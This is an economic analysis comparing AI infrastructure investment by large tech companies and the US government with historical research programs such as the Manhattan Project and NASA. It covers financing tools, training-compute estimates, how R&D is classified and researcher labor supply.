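The five companies are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with a forecast of about $755 billion for 2026. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, more than $400 billion, probably because Wachter and Wachter use fiscal years, which end in June at Microsoft and in May at Oracle.

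The companies have since raised their spending plans. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the spending that all of them except Oracle report each quarter. These four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. Adding the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter expected from Oracle brings the total to about $800 billion, or 2.5 percent of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

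Estimates of investment within the United States are lower. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts AI infrastructure at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, adds up data center construction, networking equipment and spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses a similar method and gets 1.3 percent for the third quarter, with the share on track to reach 1.6 percent by the end of the year. Some of the difference is six months of growth, and some probably comes from communications equipment, where Furman uses the whole national category and Epoch estimates only the part that goes into data centers.

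| Measure | Period | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure in the US (Juniewicz) | First quarter 2026 | – | 0.8% |
| Data center investment in the US above its earlier trend (Furman) | Third quarter 2026 | – | 1.3% |
| All US investment in data centers, computers and communications equipment (Furman) | 2026, annual rate | $840 billion | 2.5% |
| Five companies' worldwide capital expenditure (Wachter and Wachter) | 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
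| The same, forecast in June (Wachter and Wachter) | 2026 | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| Four companies' worldwide plans, without Oracle (Fitzgerald) | 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

The 2.5 percent for the five companies is not directly comparable to the 1.86 percent of GDP that the government spent on research in 1964. The company totals are worldwide, and Williams estimates that only 70 to 75 percent of the money goes to the United States, which would reduce the figure to between 1.7 and 1.9 percent. The totals also include Amazon's warehouses and the servers behind Google's search engine.

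Other errors may make the total too low. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that technology companies increasingly lease data centers that others paid to build, so their own capital expenditure may understate total investment. Wachter and Wachter also count about $38 billion of investment in 2025 by smaller firms outside the five.

Federal research figures mostly cover the work itself, including researchers' pay, whereas capital expenditure covers buildings and machines but not the salaries of the people who design the models. Those buildings and machines also last for years. Google told investors that about 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter went into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest into data centers, which last seven to 40 years.

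Individual programs make a fairer comparison, because the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent of GDP included its factories and NASA's 0.8 percent included its launch pads. By Furman's estimate, the US buildout's share is now more than three times the Manhattan Project's and over one and a half times NASA's. It is still below the 1964 peak for all federal research. Private investment has therefore clearly overtaken both programs, but whether it has overtaken the whole federal research budget of the 1960s depends on the measure.

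The buildout also consists of several competing projects. The next table uses Fitzgerald's figures for 2026, taking the midpoint where a company gave a range. It estimates the US portion from Williams's figures for the share of each company's long-lived assets located in the country.

| Company | Worldwide, 2026 | Share of assets in the US | Estimated US portion | US portion as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
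| Amazon | $220 billion | 73.5% | $162 billion | 0.51% |
| Alphabet | $200 billion | 75.3% | $151 billion | 0.47% |
| Meta | $140 billion | 86.2% | $121 billion | 0.38% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 60.2% | $102 billion | 0.32% |

Amazon and Alphabet each exceed the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP but fall short of NASA's. Amazon's worldwide total is close to the roughly $240 billion that the federal government authorized for all R&D in 2026.

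None of this exceeds the caps that Carey and Cotra proposed, because both apply to a single experiment or training run, and the companies divide their money among many clusters and uses. A run costing $200 billion, Carey's cap, would take about a year of Alphabet's entire capital expenditure.

Past infrastructure booms may be a better comparison for total AI investment than research programs. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that building 183 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032, and starting work on later projects, would cost $10.3 trillion. That averages 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the American canal, railroad, highway or telecommunications booms. Williams cites an estimate that railroad investment peaked at about 6 percent of GDP in the 1880s. Both can be right if railroad investment averaged much less over the whole boom than at its peak.

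### Federal AI spending in 2026

Federal spending aimed directly at AI is small by comparison. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $5 billion in a little over two days. The pledge is to pay for research awards, datasets and facilities with money from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, so it may add little to total federal spending. On the day of the pledge, the White House's science adviser told Congress that overall research funding would fall in 2027.

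The Pentagon has requested much more for fiscal 2027, including $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk. Of this, $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" that the Pentagon would build over several years. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a further $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics, meaning the supply of forces under attack. Much of that would buy aircraft and boats rather than computing.

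Even if the Pentagon spent the whole $46 billion in one year, that would be 0.14 percent of GDP, about a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share. It would also be about 6 percent of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026.

Congress may not provide the $4.2 billion requested in one procurement line for data centers and chips that the government would own. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* notes that the line had no funding in 2025 or 2026 and depends entirely on the proposed reconciliation act.

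### Contracts, loans, equity and compulsion

A state with a small AI budget may still have significant influence over AI. When companies own most of the computing hardware, a government can direct some of it without paying to build it.

The simplest way is a long-term contract, which the Pentagon could use to reserve computing time. It has negotiated such agreements for missiles, fixing prices and giving manufacturers enough certainty to invest their own money in factories, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh explains that lenders finance data centers largely based on long leases to creditworthy tenants, and a federal agency would be very creditworthy. The government would pay rent over several years while private lenders put up the capital.

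Loans reduce the recorded cost even more, because the federal budget records a loan's expected long-run cost to the government, mainly from defaults, rather than the amount lent. The reconciliation act of 2025 lets the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lend up to $200 billion, and the Pentagon has requested $20 billion to cover the expected cost. Lending all $200 billion in one year would equal 0.6 percent of GDP, more than the Manhattan Project's peak share, but the budget would record a cost of only 0.06 percent.

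Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs $41 billion, so $200 billion would pay for almost five. But the office's purpose is much broader than AI, and it could not lend the money again until borrowers repaid it.

AI companies have shown interest in this kind of help. According to Brookings, an OpenAI executive suggested a government guarantee for financing AI infrastructure, then backed away after criticism. Brookings compares the proposed guarantee with the land grants and long-term loans that helped private companies build the transcontinental railroad.

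The government can also buy part of a company. The Pentagon has asked for $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, whose possible investments include AI hardware. The Pentagon says the fund would then be financed by its returns and asset sales, without further appropriations. A minority stake would give the government some influence over a chip company, but probably not control of its production.

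Compulsion is the cheapest option and the most politically difficult. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. The first Trump administration used it to obtain ventilators during the Covid pandemic, and President Biden used it for baby formula. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

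Officials have already considered using the act in disputes with AI companies. It came up in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave the AI company Anthropic an ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). In November, the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had weighed using the act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, an administration official said the law could force Nvidia to move production to less profitable military work. A Pentagon official denied that the discussions took place.

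The government can compel companies to fill its orders first, but it still has to pay for them. It also has little legal power over factories abroad, and Furman assumes that the United States imports about 90 percent of the computers in the buildout.

### From a share of GDP to a training run

Arden Berg and Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's study of a national project, show in a note how they get from Apollo-level spending to a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP:

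1. The project spends $244 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of GDP. Berg and Ho assume that 80 percent of it buys hardware, which leaves $195 billion.
2. The project buys chips for three years. Each year a dollar buys 30 percent more computation, so the three purchases are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times the first one. That is the equivalent of $779 billion at the first year's prices.
3. An H100 chip performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of cost, so all the chips together perform 1.7 × 10²² per second.
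4. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At full speed the chips would perform 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations in that time.
5. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. Berg and Ho assume 40 percent utilization, which lowers the total to 5.9 × 10²⁸.
6. The project trains with 8-bit numbers instead of more precise 16-bit ones. This doubles the speed of the chips and gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

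The hardware share in the first step looks slightly high. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt campus, or 68 percent. Using that figure lowers the result to about 1.0 × 10²⁹.

The same method works for any other share of GDP as long as prices stay fixed.

| Share of GDP | Historical counterpart | Spending per year | Training run (FLOP) |
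|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.8% | NASA, 1966 | $244 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.86% | All federal research, 1964 | $567 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 40% | US defense at the peak of the Second World War | $12.2 trillion | 5.9 × 10³⁰ |

Raising spending from the 1964 research share of GDP to a wartime share makes the training run about 21 times larger. If training compute grows four- or fivefold a year, that increase equals only about two years of growth. The increase from NASA's share to the 1964 share equals six or seven months.

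Recent growth may be somewhat slower than that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the gap between the two shares equals just over two and a half years of growth. But the capacity of one site is only a proxy for the size of a training run, since developers can also train for longer or link several sites.

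The two-year figure also assumes that growth continues at the same pace until spending reaches the higher cap. Much of the recent growth has come from higher spending. If spending stopped rising at 1.86 percent of GDP, a project would have to rely on cheaper chips, and at Berg and Ho's rate of 30 percent a year it would need almost 12 years to make up a factor of 21. The choice between research and total war as the historical comparison therefore matters much only to a forecaster who expects spending to reach the lower cap.

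### What fixed prices leave out

Berg and Ho acknowledge that they ignore the effect of extra demand on chip prices. That is reasonable at $244 billion a year, which was close to what they forecast American companies would spend on AI hardware anyway. But it doesn't work at $12.2 trillion, almost 17 times what the four largest investors plan to spend worldwide in 2026 on everything from chips to warehouses.

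Prices are already rising at a much lower level of spending. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that demand from data centers has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise headline inflation. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's main type of memory chip, according to Soto and colleagues, so new supply depends heavily on how quickly they can expand. The buildout may also be drawing resources from other construction. Furman finds that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent in a year, after adjusting for costs.

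Electricity would be another limit. Berg and Ho estimate that a cluster able to perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would need 7.4 gigawatts. A run of 5.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need roughly 150 gigawatts at the same efficiency, about four fifths of the US capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete by 2032. A state that tried to spend 40 percent of GDP on a training run within three years would mostly bid up the price of scarce chips and power. The real gap between the research and wartime shares is therefore probably much smaller than a factor of 21.

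Berg and Ho's other estimate shows why control of private hardware may matter more than the federal budget. They project what American companies will spend on AI chips and suppose that the government pools all the chips. The pool would equal about 27 million H100 chips, enough for the 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP run. That is more than the project could buy with NASA's share of GDP, and slightly more than with the 1964 share. They think pooling alone would put the largest training run about a year ahead of schedule.

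### Investors, customers and the state's motives

Private investment may not last. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in one day in October 2026 after disappointing results, erasing $500 billion of market value (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. The combined free cash flow of the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally fell by 70 percent, to $62 billion. Companies increasingly borrow to build, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the loans depend on a few large tenants and on chips that may soon be obsolete.

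There is little sign yet that investment is falling. Amazon and Google both told investors in October that they would spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending could reach a trillion dollars. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. Investment would have to fall by nearly 40 percent to bring Furman's 1.3 percent down to NASA's share, and by about 70 percent to match the Manhattan Project's. Crashes on that scale have happened in other industries, but one in AI would leave the existing data centers standing, and a government could probably rent or buy them cheaply.

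Another objection is that much of the hardware serves users. Carollo and colleagues note that companies use data centers to do research, train models and run finished ones. Meta told investors that Muse, its personal AI agent, is "very compute-intensive to run". The 1.3 percent is therefore well above what companies spend on training. Pooling the hardware for one enormous training run would also mean cutting off paying customers for months. Berg and Ho's calculation leaves out that cost, which would not appear in the federal budget either.

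The most important objection is that companies and governments invest for different reasons. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment, and infer that the companies must expect AI to become about 2.7 times as productive. A government that builds AI for defense earns no comparable revenue and has to justify the cost to taxpayers. Investors' willingness to put 1.3 percent of GDP into data centers is therefore weak evidence that Congress would do the same.

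For that reason, the historical shares can still help estimate the government's own contribution. If the government added NASA's 0.8 percent of GDP to the current private buildout, the total would be about 2.1 percent, above the 1964 peak in the science foundation's series, although the government's own share would not be a record. But the government would be competing with companies for the same chips, and some of the federal money would buy hardware that companies would otherwise have bought, so the total would rise by less than 0.8 percent of GDP.

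## Whether training compute is research or the purchase of equipment

The case for limiting state spending on AI to about 2 percent of GDP depends on counting a training run as research, while the case for a higher limit depends on counting the chips as equipment that a state buys in bulk. Each description fits part of the spending. A training run is an attempt to make something new, and its designers don't know in advance how well the model will work. But most of the money buys chips, which are a finished product with a known price and performance.

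Whether training compute counts as research or equipment determines which past spending to compare it with. If it is research, the federal research total is a fair comparison. If it is equipment, the closest comparison is spending on things like uranium plants and missile fleets, which the government mostly paid for from accounts outside that total.

### Factories and laboratories in the Manhattan Project

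The atomic bomb is a good test case because people usually remember it as a triumph of physics. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists what each site cost through the end of 1945. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) adds how much of each sum went to "plant". The official history he uses doesn't define the word, but he thinks it most plausibly means construction and large one-time purchases, not running costs such as wages and electricity.

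| Site or purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share of project | Plant as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all sites | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| – K-25 uranium plant | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| – Y-12 uranium plant | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | 27 | 1% | 44% |
| Hanford plutonium works | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium and other raw materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
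| Research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge alone cost almost seven times as much as Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggests that the project was arguably more industrial production than research. He thinks Germany came nowhere near a bomb mainly because it never started an industrial program, and that gaps in its physics mattered much less.

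The project cost about 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year. The next table shows how much smaller that figure is under narrower definitions of research. Its estimates apply each part's share of total project spending to the peak year, because Brookings reports that the yearly costs of each site are apparently unknown.

| What counts | Amount ($ million) | Share of GDP, peak year | Same share of the 2023 economy |
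|---|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 1,890 | 0.4% | $110 billion |
| Running costs at all sites | 508 | 0.11% | $30 billion |
| Los Alamos, Clinton Laboratories and the research line | 171 | 0.04% | $10 billion |
| Running costs of those three | 58 | 0.01% | $3 billion |

The last row is closest to OMB's outlay series, which excludes research plant. A forecaster who applied that definition strictly would put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about 0.01% of GDP.

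That seems too narrow, because much of the factories' purpose was to find out whether a bomb was possible. The Army built three different kinds of uranium plant at Oak Ridge as well as the plutonium works at Hanford, because it didn't yet know which method would work. It also paid for heavy water in case graphite failed to work in the reactors. The project had produced only four bombs by the end of the war, at an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. Under today's federal rules, an agency could argue that the first plant of each kind was a full-scale demonstration and therefore experimental development.

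### Three ways to pay for the same cluster

Official definitions of research start with the purpose of the work. The *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's handbook for research statistics, requires research to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A training run at a new scale should meet all five criteria. Running the finished model for users does not, and retraining an old model by an established method is a doubtful case.

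Definitions of R&D differ more in how they treat equipment. US federal statistics classify large research assets with a useful life of at least two years as research plant, whoever owns them. The *Frascati Manual* counts the full purchase price as R&D capital expenditure in the year of purchase and excludes later depreciation. The US survey of businesses counts yearly depreciation instead of the purchase price.

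The table applies these rules to a cluster that does AI research for the government.

| Arrangement | US federal statistics | *Frascati Manual* |
|---|---|---|
| The government owns the cluster | Chips and buildings are research plant. Staff and electricity are the conduct of R&D, with the government as funder and performer. | The purchase is capital expenditure on R&D by government. Staff and electricity are current expenditure. |
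| A government laboratory rents it by the hour | The rent is a running cost of the laboratory's R&D. The cloud company performs no research. | The rent is current expenditure on R&D by government. |
| A company owns it and develops a model under a federal contract | The payment is the conduct of R&D, with the government as funder and business as performer. | The company is the performer. Its purchases for research count in the year it makes them. |

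If the government bought the chips, the research outlays OMB reports would rise only by the cost of staff and electricity. They would rise by the rent if it rented the chips, and by the contract price if it paid a company to develop the model, although the same chips might be doing the same calculations in each case. If the company instead sold the Pentagon access to a finished model, the payment would be an ordinary purchase of services and would not count as R&D.

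The third arrangement would show up most clearly in the survey series. In 2024 the federal government paid for $28.3 billion of research by businesses, in 2017 dollars, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. That is about $36 billion in current dollars, so one contract worth $40 billion a year would more than double federal funding of business research.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, explain that in the national accounts, data centers and model development both add to investment, while the computing that data centers sell is either final consumption or an input to other industries. Adding a cloud company's chip purchases to its customers' research budgets therefore counts some of the same hardware twice.

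This problem is common because the leading developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that its competitor xAI had built for its own models, and part of a second site. The chips stayed in place, but their use passed from xAI's research and products to Anthropic's.

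Leaving out research plant mattered little in the 1960s, since including it raises federal R&D obligations for fiscal 1964 by only 8 percent. In AI, equipment is the largest cost, so a definition that excludes it would leave out most of a project's cost.

### How developers divide their computing

Even a cluster that belongs to an AI developer is only partly a research facility, because developers also use their chips for inference, or running finished models for users. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI with those in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published their accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. The figures for final training runs cover slightly different periods from the rest.

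| Developer | R&D compute ($ million) | Inference compute ($ million) | R&D share of compute | Final training runs as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% | 12.3% |

OpenAI's inference figure comes from press reports that Epoch AI collected. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), is that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. The research share therefore fell by roughly a third in a year, as more people used OpenAI's products.

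Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, are a small part of research computing. The rest goes to smaller experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run from the number of operations it needed, the speed of the chips and the hourly price of renting them. MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and without that model the figure would be about 12 percent. The percentages are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations because experiments leave chips idle more often.

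If OpenAI's ratio stayed the same in 2025, final training runs used only about 5 percent of its computing. To forecast how large a training run a budget could buy, Cotra assumed that a whole project would cost five times as much as its final run, but OpenAI's research computing alone cost about ten times as much as its final runs in 2024. At that ratio, the same budget would pay for a run half the size. A state that copied methods already proven by companies could presumably get a larger run for its money, though Denain and Wu find only weak evidence that developers that trail the leaders spend less on experiments.

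Computing also takes up most of these companies' research budgets. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024, according to accounts published in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The $5 billion of research computing would be 64 percent of that, if both figures cover the same costs. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's R&D spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, and $10.59 billion of that (55 percent) went to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of computing.

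For the other three companies, dividing research computing by all spending except inference gives a minimum for computing's share of research spending, because the remaining costs include sales and administration. That minimum is 59 percent for Anthropic, 51 percent for MiniMax and 60 percent for Z.ai. Staff are still a large expense, so a state's AI research budget would need to cover salaries as well as chips.

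More recent accounts are less informative because they don't separate research from serving users. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they divide computing among uses and what share of research spending goes to capital, and that governments set up confidential reporting of both. The data would be used to track how far AI is automating AI research, but statisticians would need much the same data to classify a cluster.

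Some computing would be hard to classify even with full records. Developers run finished models to generate training data, and Denain and Wu note that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, consists largely of inference (running the model to produce output). Chips do the same kind of work when customers use a model, so this computing counts as research only because of its purpose.

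### A $100 billion cluster as an illustration

Suppose the government buys a cluster for $100 billion and uses 40 percent of its capacity for training and experiments and the rest to run models for agencies. Both numbers are invented for the example. The table uses an assumed GDP of $32 trillion and, where it spreads the cost over time, an assumed hardware life of four years. It leaves out the cost of staff and electricity.

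| Way of counting the hardware | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All of it as equipment, in the year of purchase | $100 billion | 0.31% |
| The research portion, in the year of purchase | $40 billion | 0.13% |
| All of it, spread over four years | $25 billion a year | 0.08% |
| The research portion, spread over four years | $10 billion a year | 0.03% |
| Final training runs only, at a tenth of the research portion | $4 billion | 0.01% |
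| OMB's research outlays, if the government owns the cluster | 0 | 0% |

None of these figures is wrong, but each should be compared with a historical figure counted in the same way. Counted as equipment, the cluster comes to 0.31 percent of GDP, about three quarters of the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent, which includes factories. Counted as research, it comes to 0.13 percent, more than three times the 0.04 percent that went to the project's laboratories. The cluster's full cost is almost nine times that of the laboratories alone, but that comparison counts equipment on only one side.

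If only part of the computing counts as research, a research limit also allows total spending on chips to exceed it. For example, if the limit were the 1964 peak of 1.86 percent of GDP and research were 40 percent of the computing, a state could spend 4.65 percent of GDP on chips. Using the 1964 peak to limit total spending requires counting all the chips as research, including those used to write reports for the Department of Veterans Affairs. It would be more consistent to apply the peak only to the research portion and find another comparison for the rest.

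Classifying training compute as research or equipment does not determine how much a state will pay for it. Congress could approve the same cluster as research plant, as procurement or as a contract for services, and its willingness would depend on what members expected to get for the money. OMB's series doubled in 1959, probably just because an agency counted more of its existing work. The label does affect which committee or official controls the money. The Pentagon has already put its $4.2 billion request for government-owned data centers and chips in a procurement line.

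### Research first, expansion later

A state AI effort could also begin as research and turn into procurement, as the atomic bomb project did. According to Gross and Sampat, the National Defense Research Committee was originally supposed only to establish that new weapons were practical and useful, and the military would then develop and manufacture them. The bomb project followed that order, starting with small fission contracts, then moving to the Army's factories and later to the much larger purchases of the 1950s.

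Developers' accounts fit this pattern fairly well. Z.ai, which had only $27 million of revenue in the first half of 2025, used almost all its computing for research, while OpenAI, with about a billion users, used about half. A state project might likewise spend most of its first years on experiments, then expand if officials wanted millions of copies of the result.

The mixed answer suggests using a different comparison for each stage. The first stage should be compared with a research program, including its factories and test sites, such as the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of GDP or NASA at 0.8 percent. The second should be compared with weapons procurement, which reached roughly 3 percent of GDP for the whole nuclear force in the late 1950s.

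Research and production would overlap more for AI than they did for the atomic bomb. As OpenAI expanded in 2025, its R&D spending more than doubled, even though research took a smaller share of its computing. The hardware can also be switched between research and running finished models, so a state that justified a large purchase by the demand for finished models would also have much of the equipment for its next research project.

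## Whether the 1964 peak reflected a limit on means or on demand

Federal research spending may have stopped rising near 2 percent of GDP because the country had too few scientists and engineers to use more money well, or because the government had most of what it wanted and turned to other things. The 1964 peak can serve as an upper limit for state spending on AI only if whatever stopped the earlier increase would also constrain AI spending.

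The spending record is evidence against a lasting limit on means. Real federal spending fell in the decade after 1964, whereas a country doing as much research as it usefully could would tend to stay at that level. Total US research spending, including by companies, is now a larger share of GDP than it was in 1964, so the economy was able to support more research.

### The supply of scientists and engineers

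The case for a limit on means rests mostly on researchers' pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, explains this with the equation E = N × w. If people are the only input, research spending (E) equals the number of researchers (N) times their average wage (w). If N cannot grow, extra spending raises wages without producing more research. A doctorate takes four to eight years, so N cannot grow quickly.

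In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) tested this by comparing changes in federal research spending from 1968 to 1994 with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending as a share of GDP grew by 11 percent. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent.

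According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, did not. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore an unlikely explanation.

A laboratory that spent its whole budget on physicists and received 11 percent more money could hire only about 4.5 percent more of them at the higher wage. Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies without federal contracts also have to pay the higher wages, so they can afford less research. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) still cites this result when counting research displaced at other firms as a cost of new research.

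Later studies mostly confirm that research money raises pay, but they disagree about how much research it adds. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of researchers' wages. When the covered fraction rose by 10 percent, wages rose by about 2 percent in the short run and 2.4 percent in the long run. *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* (Howell and Brown, 2020) found that research grants to small firms raised the pay of existing employees, but the firms also hired more people. Howell and Brown think that firms short of cash had underpaid their staff at first and made up for it later. Higher pay after a grant therefore does not always mean that labor is scarce.

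Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviews about 20 years of studies and concludes that public support leads companies to spend more on research. Higher wages could explain part of that extra spending, but not the gains in innovation and productivity that Fornaro also reports. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, find that increases in nondefense research funding eventually lead to more researchers and more doctorates in science and engineering, which suggests that the supply of researchers responds to funding, but slowly.

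Goolsbee's data also begin four years after the peak, so they cannot show that a shortage caused it. The supply of researchers grew during the boom, with scientists and engineers working in R&D rising from about 0.3 percent of the labor force in 1950 to 0.8 percent in the late 1960s, according to data that Romer reproduces. The share then stayed roughly level into the 1990s. Romer takes this as a sign that universities respond poorly to demand, since employers' demand for skilled workers in general kept growing. But the share would also be expected to level off if the largest buyer of research had cut back.

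### A limit on speed

The supply of researchers limits how fast a government can usefully expand research. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines what happened when Congress roughly doubled the National Institutes of Health budget, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and then let inflation erode it.

Researchers can be treated as a stock that needs constant replacement, like machinery. If 5 percent of a field's 1,000 researchers leave each year, 50 newcomers a year keep the number steady. Doubling the field in one year takes 1,050 newcomers, but keeping it at 2,000 afterwards takes only 100 a year. A sudden expansion therefore requires far more training capacity than the field will need a year later.

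The medical research boom followed this pattern. Laboratories hired many more postdocs, researchers with a doctorate but no permanent post, while the number of senior scientists running projects barely changed. When growth stopped, young researchers struggled to win grants of their own. Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output, although they could not tell what would have happened without it. They recommend that governments choose a target share of GDP for research and approach it gradually.

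Some of the money behind the rapid growth before 1964 must also have gone into higher salaries. But a limit on the speed of growth would only have slowed it, and doesn't explain why spending later fell.

### Missiles, the moon and Vietnam

The budget decisions of the 1960s are better evidence, and they suggest the limit was mainly on demand. The table shows budget authority for space, from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, and the Pentagon's research outlays, from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*, in billions of dollars.

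| Fiscal year | NASA | Military space programs | Pentagon research outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 3.67 | 1.55 | 6.79 |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 1.60 | 7.42 |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 1.57 | 6.62 |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 1.69 | 6.68 |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 1.66 | – |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 1.92 | – |
| 1969 | 3.99 | 2.01 | – |

The Pentagon cut back first, reducing its research outlays by 11 percent in fiscal 1965. That fiscal year ended in June 1965, before the Vietnam War became very expensive, so the war cannot explain why military research spending began to fall. Missiles that had needed years of development in the 1950s were by then in service, so one would expect development spending to fall. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute much of the longer decline to Congress, which scaled back the Pentagon and NASA after the moon landing and the deployment of the nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines.

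NASA's budget depended on a fixed goal with a date. In October 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran its human spaceflight program, wanted NASA to ask Congress for a supplemental appropriation. His superior, Robert Seamans, refused, according to the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*. Seamans thought the $2.06 billion and $3.40 billion already planned for fiscal 1963 and 1964 would be enough for a landing in 1967. The next year, Congress gave NASA about $600 million less for fiscal 1964 than President Kennedy had requested. Support for unlimited spending on the moon race was weakening before the peak.

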